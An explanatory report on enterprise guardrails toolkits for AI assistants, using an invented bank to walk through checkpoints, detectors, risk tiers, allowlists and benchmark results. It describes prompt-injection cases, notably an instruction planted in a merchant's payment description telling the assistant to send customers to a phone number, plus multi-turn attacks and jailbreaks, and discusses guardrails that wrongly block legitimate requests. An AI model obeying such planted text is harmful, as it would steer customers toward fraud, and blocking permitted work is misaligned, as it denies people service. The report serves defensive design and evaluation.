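# Guardrails toolkits for generative AI assistants in enterprises: how risk-based guardrails are set and refined over time

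## What a guardrails toolkit is and where it acts

A guardrails toolkit is software that a company uses to check what goes into its AI assistant, what comes out, and what the assistant does in other systems in between. Each check, called a guardrail, is a component outside the AI model that can allow, change, block or escalate what passes through it. The company sets the rules and uses the toolkit to define, run, test and update the checks. The chip maker NVIDIA published an early open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, in 2023. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle now offer guardrails as part of their cloud services, and a company can also build its own.

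### The parts of an assistant

An enterprise assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company usually rents the model from a vendor and adapts it to a job by adding a system prompt, a store of company documents, and tools. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the application places before every conversation, covering the assistant's purpose, its tone, and what it must refuse. When a question arrives, the application searches the documents and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, so that an answer about fees can rest on the current fee table. Tools are functions in other software that the model can request by writing a function's name and arguments. The model produces only text, so the application carries out the request, for example by looking up a balance or freezing a card.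 Vendors call an assistant that works through several such steps an agent.

The model's input therefore contains much more than the customer's words. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists system instructions, search results, conversation history and short examples as text that may accompany them. Some of this text may come from people the company has never vetted.

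### What a guardrail adds

A hypothetical bank has an assistant that answers customers' questions about cards and accounts and receives 100,000 messages a day. The bank does not want it to recommend investments. The bank could put that rule in the model's training, in the system prompt or in a guardrail.

Training the model to follow a rule is the least practical option. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, call such rules "embedded" and point out that they are hard to change once the model is running. The usual training methods also need a large set of human-rated examples for each rule. And vendors train their models against general harms, whereas praising a bond fund is harmless almost everywhere except in this bank's chat.

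The system prompt is very easy to change, and Rebedea and colleagues described prompting as the most common way to add custom rules. But the model receives those rules in the same input as the customer's message and the retrieved passages, and the same model has to follow the rules and write the answer. A persistent customer may steer it away from the rules, and so may a prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an assistant follow instructions its operator did not authorise. When the model departs from the system prompt, nothing in the system detects it.

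A guardrail has a narrower job. It receives the draft answer and a single question (does this recommend an investment?) and returns a verdict that the application can record and act on. The bank can replace the main model and keep the guardrail. The guardrail will still make mistakes, and Oracle, in guidance on its own cloud guardrails, tells teams to plan for them. A false block stops a legitimate message or action, while a false allow lets through one that breaks a rule. Rebedea and colleagues said their toolkit should not be used alone if a company can avoid it, above all for safety, and saw it as a complement to model training.

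A guardrail also doesn't fix faulty access control. If the assistant can retrieve another customer's statement, the bank has to correct the data permissions, and a filter on the answer is at best a backup.

### One message through the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point where a guardrail runs. Suppose a customer of the invented bank types in her full card number, says she does not recognise a 240-euro hotel charge, and asks the assistant to freeze the card. She also asks whether she should move her savings into the bank's bond fund.

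The user-input checkpoint receives her message before the model does. A pattern match finds the card number and replaces it with a placeholder, a second check finds no prompt injection, and the checkpoint returns the altered message. The bank could have blocked the message here because it mentions the bond fund. Blocking early saves money. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer of that service pays nothing for the main model when a guardrail stops the input, but pays for the whole answer when a guardrail stops the output. But blocking would also have discarded a fraud report because of a side question about savings, so the bank lets the message through.

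Next the application searches the bank's documents and finds four passages. The retrieved-text checkpoint drops one that is for staff only and returns the other three.

The model now writes a request to list recent card payments. The tool-call checkpoint receives the tool's name and arguments, here an account number and a date range, and returns them unchanged. Permissions separately determine whether the assistant may use the tool at all. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes this separation, in which one function authorises an agent's actions and guardrails examine the content going into and out of them.

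The list of payments comes back through the tool-response checkpoint. Merchants write the descriptions on card payments, and one description contains an instruction for the assistant to direct the customer to a certain phone number. This is a prompt injection by someone outside the chat. The checkpoint removes that description and returns the rest of the list. The model then requests a freeze on the card. The tool-call checkpoint runs again, and this time it holds the request until the customer confirms it.

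The output checkpoint comes last. It receives the draft answer and, if the bank wants the two compared, the passages the answer was based on. The draft confirms the freeze, explains how to dispute the charge, and adds that the bond fund would suit her. Products handle such a draft differently. In Amazon's service, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, masking works only for sensitive information such as names and email addresses. For a forbidden topic, the guardrail replaces the whole answer with a standard message, so the customer would not be told that her card is frozen. To keep the good part of the answer, the bank must write its own code, for instance to send the draft back to the model with a request to leave the advice out.

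Toolkits have different checkpoints and different names for them. NVIDIA calls them rails in *Guardrail Types*, and Microsoft calls them intervention points in its Foundry documentation. Microsoft also has a separate open-source Agent Governance Toolkit with eight checkpoints, which are listed in a guide to using it with agentgateway, a proxy for agent traffic (agentgateway, 2026).

| Checkpoint | NeMo Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry | Agent Governance Toolkit |
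|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Input rail | User input | Input |
| Retrieved text | Retrieval rail | No separate point | Before the model call |
| Tool call | Execution rail | Tool call (preview, agents only) | Before the tool call |
| Tool response | Execution rail | Tool response (preview, agents only) | After the tool call |
| Output | Output rail | Output | Output |
| Others | Dialog rail, which steers the conversation across turns | None | Agent start, after the model call, agent shutdown |

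Checkpoints also differ in how much context they receive. A guardrail that receives only the latest message will miss an attack spread over five messages. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 AWS opened a restricted trial of checks that also receive the system prompt and earlier turns. AWS gave no figures for how well these checks work.

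### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

Three things happened to the sentence about the bond fund, and product descriptions tend to run them together under the word "guardrail".

First, a detector flagged it. A detector is the component that judges whether a message or action breaks a rule. A rule states what a particular assistant may or may not do, specifically enough for two reviewers to apply it the same way. Pattern matches, trained classifiers and language models can all serve as detectors, and many return a score instead of a yes or no. Then the bank's policy determined the response. A policy is the versioned set of rules, thresholds and responses in force for one assistant, and a threshold is the score or level at which a finding triggers a response. Finally, software carried out the response by withholding the answer.

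The clearest example of detection alone is AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks interface. According to AWS's *Concepts*, its checks return scores but don't block, mask or rewrite anything. The customer's application must decide how to respond to the scores and carry out that response. According to *Interventions*, part of the manual for the open-source agent framework Strands Agents, the developer's code returns a decision (proceed, deny, guide, confirm or transform) and the framework enforces it. Foundry can handle detection, decision and enforcement. A classification model flags a risk, a severity setting determines whether the flag counts, and the service does the blocking.

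In a sample record that AWS publishes, the guardrail has detected violence with low confidence. The filter is set to its highest strength, which would normally block even a low-confidence detection. The recorded action is "NONE" because the operator has turned off enforcement to monitor detections without blocking content.

The distinction matters most when something goes wrong, because a customer who gets a wrong refusal cannot tell which of the three failed. The detector may have misclassified the customer's message, or it may have classified the message correctly and the rule was too broad. When something harmful gets through, the detector may never have run. This can easily happen by accident in Foundry because, as Microsoft explains, a guardrail on an agent fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. If a team gives its agent a new guardrail that covers violence in user input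 and output but leaves out tool calls, Foundry does not scan the tool calls for violence, even if the model's own guardrail covers them, and a better detector would not fix this. Oracle similarly says that teams using its service must connect guardrails to each application and should not assume that every call to a model passes through them.

### The possible responses

A policy can attach any of six responses to a finding.

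- Allow: the message or action goes ahead unchanged.
- Log: it goes ahead, and the system records the finding for later review.
- Warn: it goes ahead with a notice to the user, for example that the chat is no place for card numbers.
- Redact: the guardrail removes or masks the offending part and passes on the rest.
- Block: the guardrail stops the message or action, usually with a standard reply in its place.
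- Escalate: the system holds the message or action until a person decides. OpenAI, in its guide for agent developers, recommends such a pause before side effects like cancellations and edits.

Few products have all six built in. Bedrock's standard guardrails can block, mask or only report. Foundry can "annotate" a finding with or without blocking, but for agents it always does both, so a team cannot use the annotate setting alone to test a guardrail on an agent. Companies mostly have to write their own code for warnings and escalation.

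### NeMo Guardrails and programmable rails

Much of this design goes back to the 2023 toolkit by Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA. They wanted "programmable" rails that a developer could write outside the model, read afterwards, and use with different models. Their software runs as a proxy between the user and the model. The developer uses Colang, a language built for this purpose, to write sample user messages and specify how the conversation should proceed from there.

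When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the samples most like it and prompts the model to restate the message as a short standard phrase, called the canonical form. If the phrase matches a conversation the developer has scripted, that script determines the next step. Otherwise, the model generates one. The model then writes a reply that fits the step. For example, a question about politics can lead to a step named "bot inform cannot answer" and a polite deflection. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) observed that the method's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar samples, which makes that search its weak point.

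Other rails used separate prompts to check the user's message and the model's answer. On a test set split equally between harmful and helpful requests, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful ones without these rails and close to 99% with both on, while the rails stopped 2% of the helpful ones. Models have changed too much since then for these figures to be a useful guide now, but even a low rate of false blocks can affect many messages. Blocking 2% of the invented bank's traffic would stop 2,000 messages a day. Because these rails were themselves prompts to a language model, they could make some of the same errors as the model they guarded.

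### The kinds of toolkit in use

NeMo Guardrails is still the standard example of an open-source library. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes a Python package that a company runs itself, with a container version for production that uses the same configuration files. It has gained checks on tool calls since 2023, and developers can add their own Python functions or detectors from other firms. A library suits a company that wants to inspect and alter every part, or to keep customers' messages on its own machines (which works only if the detectors run there too). However, the company's engineers have to choose the detectors and keep the system running.

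With a cloud service, the vendor does most of that. AWS offers six safeguards in Bedrock. Four filter harmful content, topics the customer forbids, particular words and sensitive information, and the other two check answers, one against source documents and one against logical rules. In one of AWS's examples, a bank blocks illegal investment advice. A company can also run the guardrails without calling a model through Bedrock. In Microsoft's Foundry, a guardrail is a named collection of controls, each of which sets a risk, the points at which to scan for it, and the action to take. These guardrails cover only agents that a company develops in Foundry's own agent service. The newest offering is AWS Greenlight, which was in preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes it as a way to turn a company's written procedures into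 fixed limits on what agents can do.

AWS updates the models behind its safeguards from time to time, and the updates take effect without any action by the customer. They bring defences against new attacks, but they can also make a guardrail behave differently from the one the company tested. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

In-house systems are harder to describe because they are private, but vendors now sell parts for them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced the detect-only interface on 16 June 2026 for developers who want to choose different checks at each step of an agent's work and set their own thresholds and actions. AWS presents having "no versions to manage" as an advantage, but for a bank it also has a drawback. If a customer complains in October about a refusal in July, the bank needs to know which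 checks and thresholds were in force that day, and with this kind of system only its own records can show that.

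## Turning an organisation's principles into rules for one assistant

Most companies that deploy an assistant already have principles for it. In 2018, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for the use of AI in finance, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. But a principle such as "protect customers' privacy" is too broad for a detector to apply. Two reviewers who both support it could disagree about whether an answer that repeats a customer's own address breaks it. Someone has to turn the principle into a rule for one assistant, and a mistake at this stage will later look like a detector error.

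### From a principle to a rule

The hypothetical bank starts by naming possible harms. A stranger might learn a customer's balance or full card number from the assistant. A customer might also type her own card number into the chat, leaving it in logs that employees can read. Both are privacy harms, but the bank needs one check on what the assistant writes and another on what it stores.

Then the team writes down who would be harmed, in this case the customer. Even if the answer seems obvious, recording it lets the team spot rules that protect only the bank. A ban on discussing complaints, for instance, would spare the bank embarrassment without helping customers.

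The team next has to judge the likelihood and severity of each harm for this deployment. FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends that firms begin with what the application will do, whom it will affect and in what environment. The bank's assistant could leak a customer's balance because it can look up accounts, whereas an assistant that answers only from public web pages never receives that information. Severity varies even among data leaks. The bank can replace a leaked card number, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's address to a violent former partner.

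The team now writes the rule. Its first draft, "The assistant must not reveal personal data", would stop the assistant from telling customers their own balance. The second draft lets the assistant reveal account data only to the signed-in customer. Two people test this draft by separately labelling the same 50 sample messages, which include difficult cases such as a joint account holder asking what the other holder spent or a daughter using her father's login. Where their labels differ, the team rewrites the rule, usually by adding an exception or an example. The team can later derive test messages from the finished rule.

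The choice of checkpoint depends on where the information needed to apply the rule is available. A guardrail that receives only the draft answer can detect an account number in it but can't identify the account holder. When the rule is triggered, the guardrail should preserve as much of the legitimate conversation as the harm allows. The rule also needs a named owner who handles complaints about it and decides on exceptions; who approves the rule is a separate matter. Without an owner, nobody can say whether the bank intended a puzzling refusal or it was a mistake.

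The table does this for three of the bank's rules. All the entries are invented.

| | Personal data | Investment advice | Invented fee information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Protect customers' privacy | Act in customers' interests | Give accurate information |
| Harm | Someone learns another person's balance or card number | A customer moves savings into a product that doesn't suit her | A customer relies on a fee that the assistant made up |
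| Who suffers | The customer whose data leaks | The customer who asked | The customer who asked, and the bank if it has to honour the figure |
| Likelihood | Low: the account tool should return only the signed-in customer's records | Medium: customers ask about savings every day | High: a fifth of all messages concern fees |
| Severity | High, and irreversible | High for a few people | Low per case, and the bank can refund it |
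| Rule | An answer may contain account data only about the signed-in customer. No full card number may appear in the chat or its logs. | The assistant may explain what a product is. It may not tell a customer that a product suits her, or predict its return. | Every fee, rate or deadline in an answer must appear in a passage from the current fee table. |
| Checkpoint | User input, tool response and output | Output | Output, together with the retrieved passages |
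| Response | Redact card numbers; block and escalate another person's data | Send the draft back for the advice to be removed; block if that fails | Replace the figure with a link to the fee table |
| Owner | Data protection officer | Head of investment compliance | Head of card products |

The investment rule states both what is allowed and what is forbidden. Without the first sentence, which covers what is allowed, a cautious reviewer would label any mention of a bond fund as a violation, and a detector built on those labels would block questions from customers who only want to know what a bond fund is.

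### What risk frameworks contribute

A team that works only from its own principles will miss harms its members haven't thought of. A risk framework gives the team a longer list of harms to consider.

The most general one is the generative AI profile that Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a companion to its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile dates from July 2024 and was still current in April 2026, when Leung (2026), in *NIST AI 600-1*, reviewed its 12 risk categories for financial firms. She identified three as urgent: confabulation (false model output stated as fact), harmful bias, and the value chain (a firm's dependence on other companies' models and components). She also stressed that a firm using a vendor's model remains responsible for testing it in its own use.

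For each of the 12 categories, the bank's team can consider whether this assistant could cause that kind of harm. Invented fees fall under confabulation, and leaked balances fall under data privacy. The list is meant for every sector and has no separate category for unsuitable investment advice.

Sector regulators' guidance is closer to the bank's situation. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and agents. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms should assign clear accountability, identify and manage AI risks over a system's whole life cycle, and manage the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect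 in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls, the part closest to guardrails, a year later. Firms will also be accountable for AI that others develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports, so a bank that uses a cloud vendor's guardrails is still responsible for gaps in them.

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026) draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI at member banks. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, a bank selects guardrails based on the characteristics and risk level of its use, and an accompanying spreadsheet lists specific controls and the stage at which each applies. In the handbook, "guardrail" covers guidelines and processes as well as software. The two case studies are on summarising documents and generating code,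 so a team building a customer chat has to work out its own example.

The bank must still make the hardest decisions itself. MAS sensibly lets firms tailor their approach to their own risks, because a regulator can't know what every assistant is for. The bank therefore has to decide whether explaining a bond fund amounts to recommending it, and how many wrong refusals it will accept to prevent one leak. Guidance on agents is also unfinished. MAS plans to consult firms again in 2027 on what more they need, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. US federal regulators have signalled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, though Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face up to the risks anyway.

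### Risk tiers

"In proportion to the risk" usually means tiers. A company assigns each use of AI, or each rule, to a level that determines how much checking it gets. Outside examiners may also use tiers. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for US state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of the country's banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

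Multiplying likelihood by severity, the obvious way to assign tiers, can rank an irreversible harm too low. Suppose the invented bank's assistant quotes a wrong fee 40 times a day and each error costs 15 euros, or 219,000 euros a year in total. Suppose it also shows one customer's records to another once every two years, at a cost of 300,000 euros each time, or 150,000 euros a year. By this measure, wrong fees are the bigger problem. Few banks would accept that ranking, because a disclosure, unlike a wrong fee, can't be put right with a refund.

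The calculation is still worth doing because the team has to write down its guesses and can then use a few months of live records to find which were wrong. A guide by Australia's Actuaries Institute includes a worked example of this kind for a customer-facing chatbot, using a five-stage model inspired by FAIR, an information security method that estimates how often a loss occurs and how large it is. But the bank overrides the calculation in one case, putting any harm it cannot reverse into the top tier, however rare.

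In the fictional bank's scheme, a top-tier guardrail holds the answer until the check is complete, and a person reviews every finding. The middle tier uses the same check, but people review only a sample of the findings. In the bottom tier, the system logs findings and lets the answer through. Personal data and investment advice go in the top tier, fees in the middle, and tone at the bottom.

Tiers become outdated when the assistant changes. The bank may have assigned a low tier to an assistant that could only explain fees, but that tier no longer fits once a developer connects a tool that freezes cards. The bank therefore needs to reassess the tier whenever the assistant gains a tool or a data source, as well as on a fixed date each year.

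### Foundry's guided setup

Microsoft has automated part of this translation. In Foundry's guided setup, a developer answers a few questions about an agent, and the software proposes controls and the checkpoints where they should run. The table lists Microsoft's documented questions and the answers the invented bank would give.

| Question | What the answer switches on | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
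| Who will use the agent? | Public users: stricter content filtering and jailbreak protection. Internal teams: lighter controls. | Public users |
| Where does it receive inputs from? | No particular control is listed; outside inputs raise the risk of prompt injection | User messages and external services |
| Does it handle sensitive data, and does that include personal data? | Detection of personal data, and data protection controls | Yes to both |
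| Does it call external tools? | Validation of tool responses, and spotlighting | Yes |
| Can it take consequential actions, such as changing records? | Task adherence controls and action validation | Yes |
| Does it write, change or run code? | Detection of protected material, and code safety controls | No |

A Microsoft feature asks developers questions about an agent and proposes controls for its guardrail. A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Task adherence controls are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wanted. The developer can edit each proposed control before creating the guardrail. Microsoft tells teams to answer the questions separately for each agent, even when several agents use the same model. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft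 does not recommend it for production.

This is a good start for a team with no security specialist. The questions cover the features that expose an agent to attack, and a developer can answer them in minutes. For the bank, the result would include a defence against the instruction planted in a merchant's payment description, which many teams would not think of.

But the setup goes straight from features to controls without identifying the harm to prevent. It misses two of the bank's three rules: it can't propose a rule on bond funds because it has no question about what the agent is for, and none of its proposed controls compares a fee with the fee table. The personal-data rule is only partly covered, because a detector that finds account numbers will also find the customer's own, which she is entitled to see. The yes-or-no answers are also too coarse to distinguish an agent that sends appointment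 reminders from one that closes accounts, since both count as taking consequential actions.

### Whether internal users need lighter controls

The question about audience rests on the assumption that a company can relax the controls when only its own authenticated staff use the agent. This is partly justified, because the company knows who its employees are, they could lose their jobs for misusing the agent, and few of them try to jailbreak a holiday-booking assistant. Strict filters also get in the way of legitimate work, such as a fraud investigator's discussions of fraud.

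*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses employees who unintentionally leak confidential material by pasting it into a prompt. In one example, a software engineer trying to fix a login error copies the whole error report into the chat, including a working access key for a live system. The guardrail recognises the key's format, blocks the message before it leaves the company, and shows the engineer what to remove. The engineer replaces the key with a placeholder and gets help with the error. SafeGPT blocks only high-risk findings like this one. For medium risks it warns the user and waits for confirmation, and it redacts low-risk items automatically.

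The paper's test results show the risk of simply making internal controls strict. On a synthetic set of business prompts, SafeGPT caught 15 of the 22 unsafe prompts but also flagged 22 of the 28 safe ones (78.6%). These counts are inferred from the published rates, which imply a very small test set. A plain keyword list caught all 22 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14 safe ones. Desai and colleagues attribute SafeGPT's false alarms to a component that reacted to proprietary terms in harmless contexts. The paper's headline figures, including a false-positive rate below 12%, do not match its results tables. The researchers also did not measure how often employees leak data, so the paper shows how leaks can happen but little about how much they matter.

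An internal assistant also tends to have access to more than a public one, such as personnel files, contracts and source code. A prompt injection hidden in a supplier's email works the same way even if the employee who opens it is trustworthy. Lighter controls therefore make sense for jailbreaks and offensive language, but much less so for data and tools. Foundry's questions partly account for this, because an internal agent that handles personal data still gets personal data detection. That detection would not catch a leaked plan for an unreleased product, which contains no personal data, so a company worried about such leaks has to write its own rule.

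### Allowlists and blocklists

Besides its rules about particular harms, the bank needs a rule about scope, because customers will ask its assistant for tax advice, poems and help with homework. The team can write this rule as an allowlist, which describes what the assistant is meant to handle and rules out everything else, or as a blocklist, which describes what it must refuse and permits everything else. Both contain descriptions in ordinary language, such as "questions about the customer's own card payments, including disputes", and a detector compares their meaning with that of each message.

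Allowlists and blocklists fail in different ways when a case wasn't anticipated. An allowlist that omits damaged cards can block a customer who reports one, while a blocklist that omits tax questions lets the assistant improvise answers about tax law.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed comparison, describing a system that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. The paper defines an agent's "functional boundary" as what divides all possible user messages into those the agent should process and those it should reject. Nobody can list either set in full, so written descriptions in an allowlist and a blocklist approximate them. To draft the allowlist, a language model reads the agent's code, tools, system prompt and product requirements, and infers which requests the agent is supposed to support. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, recording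 verdicts on real traffic without acting on them, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. The blocklist starts from known attacks and can also cover kinds of harmless but out-of-scope requests that the agent's owner wants refused. Where entries in the two lists overlap, the team resolves the conflict so that only one rule applies to each capability.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B language model receives the lists and the message and returns one word, "allow" or "block". The same model checks the agent's answers against separate lists.

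### The PAGE benchmark

To test the approach, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation). It has 2,180 labelled user messages and assistant answers, covering four kinds of assistant: office work (email, calendar and files), Slack, banking and travel. The four domains come from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for attacks on agents, but the researchers did not run AgentDojo's tools or its indirect attacks. PAGE therefore tests how guardrails judge text, not whether they would have stopped a bad transfer halfway through.

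Most of the data is synthetic. Only 234 messages come from AgentDojo's human-written tasks, some of them adapted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972, mostly legitimate requests and answers. It refused to write attacks, so the researchers generated 582 attack and mixed messages from templates, filling in details such as account numbers and false identities. They made another 288 by giving one assistant a request meant for another. For example, a hotel booking is out of scope for a banking assistant, even though nothing in its wording looks suspicious. The remaining 104 come from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful requests.

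The main comparison leaves out 180 messages that mix permitted and forbidden content. Of the remaining 2,000, the guardrail should allow 1,004 and block 996. Pal and colleagues tried five configurations of the same detector:

- description only, with a general account of the agent and no lists;
- an allowlist;
- a refined allowlist, which the researchers reworded after studying the errors of the first;
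- a blocklist;
- the refined allowlist together with the blocklist.

In the table, the false-allow rate is a share of the forbidden messages, and the false-block rate a share of the legitimate ones.

| Configuration | Accuracy | False-allow rate | False-block rate | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
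| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

Even the detector with no lists caught 92.6% of attacks. The configurations differed mainly on harmless requests outside the agent's scope, such as hotel bookings. The blocklist alone caught 14.5% of these because it described attacks. A blocklist with many more out-of-scope topics might have done better, but someone would have to think of the topics. The detector also did worse with the blocklist alone than with no list, on both attacks and legitimate messages, perhaps because it stuck to the listed items and relied less on the agent's purpose.

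Adding the blocklist to the refined allowlist cut the false-allow rate from 4.7% to 2.0% (27 fewer messages) and raised the false-block rate from 3.6% to 8.2% (46 more messages). Pal and colleagues conclude that the allowlist is better on its own. The two counts are fairly close on PAGE, where half the messages are violations, but nearly all messages in a bank's chat are legitimate. If 2% of the invented bank's 100,000 daily messages broke a rule, the blocklist would prevent 54 false allows a day and cause about 4,500 more false blocks, or 83 for each violation stopped. That could be acceptable if the violations were fraudulent transfers, but it would be absurd if they were requests for poems.

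The results probably overstate how well allowlists work, because the researchers labelled every message according to the same allowlist that the guardrail enforces. Real allowlists fail by omitting legitimate requests, and a benchmark labelled from the list can hardly reveal those omissions. This may be why the allowlist caused no extra false blocks on PAGE, even though Pal and colleagues say elsewhere that incomplete allowlists often cause many. The researchers also revised the list after looking at errors on the benchmark, although a separate check on held-out examples supports the improvement. The average also hides differences between domains. With the refined allowlist, the false-block rate was 0.8% for travel and 6.4% for banking, the highest of the four.

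For the hypothetical bank, the evidence favours an allowlist for scope. The ban on investment advice can stay as a specific prohibition, because such advice tends to come up in conversations that are otherwise in scope. Uber still maintains a central blocklist of attack patterns for all its agents, so that finding a pattern in one agent protects the rest. Neither kind of list helps with invented fees, because a question about fees and an answer with a figure in it are both in scope. Only a comparison with the fee table shows that the figure is wrong.

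### What resists translation

Fairness is the clearest case of a principle that doesn't fit into a rule about single messages. Suppose the bank's assistant offers to waive a late fee for customers who write fluent English but only explains the fee to those who don't. Each answer is polite and correct, so a guardrail that checks answers one at a time has nothing to flag. The unfairness appears only when the answers are compared. The bank can write narrower rules, such as one against giving a customer's nationality as a reason for a decision, but these catch only the crude cases. To find the rest, it has to compare outcomes across groups of customers, and the remedy is more likely to be changing the assistant than blocking an answer. The bank can be legally exposed even if it has no good detector, since Leung connects harmful bias with US law on equal credit opportunity and on unfair or deceptive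 practices.

With tone, the problem is instead that reviewers disagree. "Be empathetic" would quickly fail the test with 50 sample messages. Some parts of it can become rules, such as "do not suggest that a fraud victim was careless", which two reviewers could probably apply the same way. The rest belongs in the system prompt, with people occasionally reading a sample of conversations. Blocking a correct answer because it sounds cold would usually leave the customer worse off.

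Mixed messages are harder because each part may be clear but call for a different response. The customer who reported a strange hotel charge and asked about the bond fund made one request that the assistant should fulfil and one that it should decline. Each of PAGE's 180 mixed messages combines a legitimate request with an out-of-scope or hostile addition. With the refined allowlist, the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them.

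Whether that is good depends on how mixed messages are labelled. Pal and colleagues scored the same verdicts in two ways. Accuracy was 95.6% and the false-block rate 3.6% when they counted mixed messages as ones to block, but accuracy fell to 88.6% and the false-block rate rose to 17.1% when they counted them as ones to allow. A vendor's error rate therefore means little until the buyer knows how the vendor labelled such messages.

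The bank should separate two kinds of message that PAGE groups together. If a customer adds a question about bond funds to a fraud report, the assistant should decline only the question. If someone adds "and send the last 50 transactions to this address" to a question about fees, blocking the whole message is reasonable, since the sender may be an attacker and can easily ask about the fees again. A detector that returns only "allow" or "block" cannot signal that just part of a message should be refused, so the rule needs a third verdict that lets the permitted part through and specifies what the assistant should leave out.

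## Choosing how each rule is checked, within a time limit

The hypothetical bank has written its rules and now needs a detector for each one. It has to consider speed as well as accuracy, because the customer waits while a blocking guardrail runs. The message about the hotel charge went through six checks in a row. These would delay the reply by 0.6 seconds if each took a tenth of a second, but by nearly 16 seconds if each took 2.6 seconds, the average for one recent detector in its fastest mode. Detectors at the same checkpoint can run at the same time, so the delay is only as long as the slowest one takes. The bank decides that each checkpoint must add at most 300 milliseconds for nine out of ten messages, which rules out some of the most capable detectors.

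### Patterns and word lists

A pattern match searches text for a fixed string or a format, such as 16 digits in groups of four. It returns the position of each match, so the guardrail can mask only the card number. The search takes almost no time and gives the same result every time. The bank can cut false matches by also running the checksum built into card numbers, an arithmetic test that nine in ten random numbers fail.

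Word lists work the same way. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, the word filters in Amazon Bedrock look for exact matches with words or phrases that the customer supplies, such as competitors' names. They fail because they ignore meaning. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), a test by the Belgian-Dutch consultancy ML6, gives the example of the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how" but can set off a filter written for English. Patterns suit rules about things with a fixed format, like card numbers and access keys, but they also miss anything in an unexpected form, such as a card number spelled out in words.

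### Personal-data recognisers

Names and addresses have no fixed format, so a recogniser, which is a trained model, uses the surrounding words to judge whether "Paris" is a customer or a city. It returns the stretch of text and its type, and the guardrail can then block the message or mask the name by replacing it with a numbered tag. Bedrock could once only block users' messages that contained personal data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* announced that it could also mask the data, so a customer who includes her address in a legitimate question can still get an answer.

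Because the recogniser works with probabilities, it will miss some unusual names and mask some shop names. It also can't identify whose data it has found, so the rule against showing one customer another's records needs ordinary code that compares the account numbers in a tool response with the signed-in customer's own. This code should run before the model receives the data.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

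A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. Bedrock's content filters, for example, cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The output is usually a score or level, but products use different scales, so a company that changes vendor can't carry its threshold over. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for South-East Asian languages, had to convert whole numbers from 0 to 7 from Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, 0 to 3 from Google's Model Armor, five named levels from Lakera Guard, and a continuous score between 0 and 1 from OpenAI.

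These classifiers are fast and can be very good at detecting the harms they were built for. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 detectors from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. On 1,400 plainly harmful or plainly harmless prompts, the best specialised model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt.

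A classifier does much worse when the rule lies outside its categories. In the same test, Azure's text filter caught 90% of hate speech and 93% of sexual content but only 13% of privacy violations and 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks. These figures come from a single run, so they are only indicative, but the pattern is expected because the filter's categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Adjusting the thresholds of such a filter will not make it detect content outside its categories, such as investment advice.

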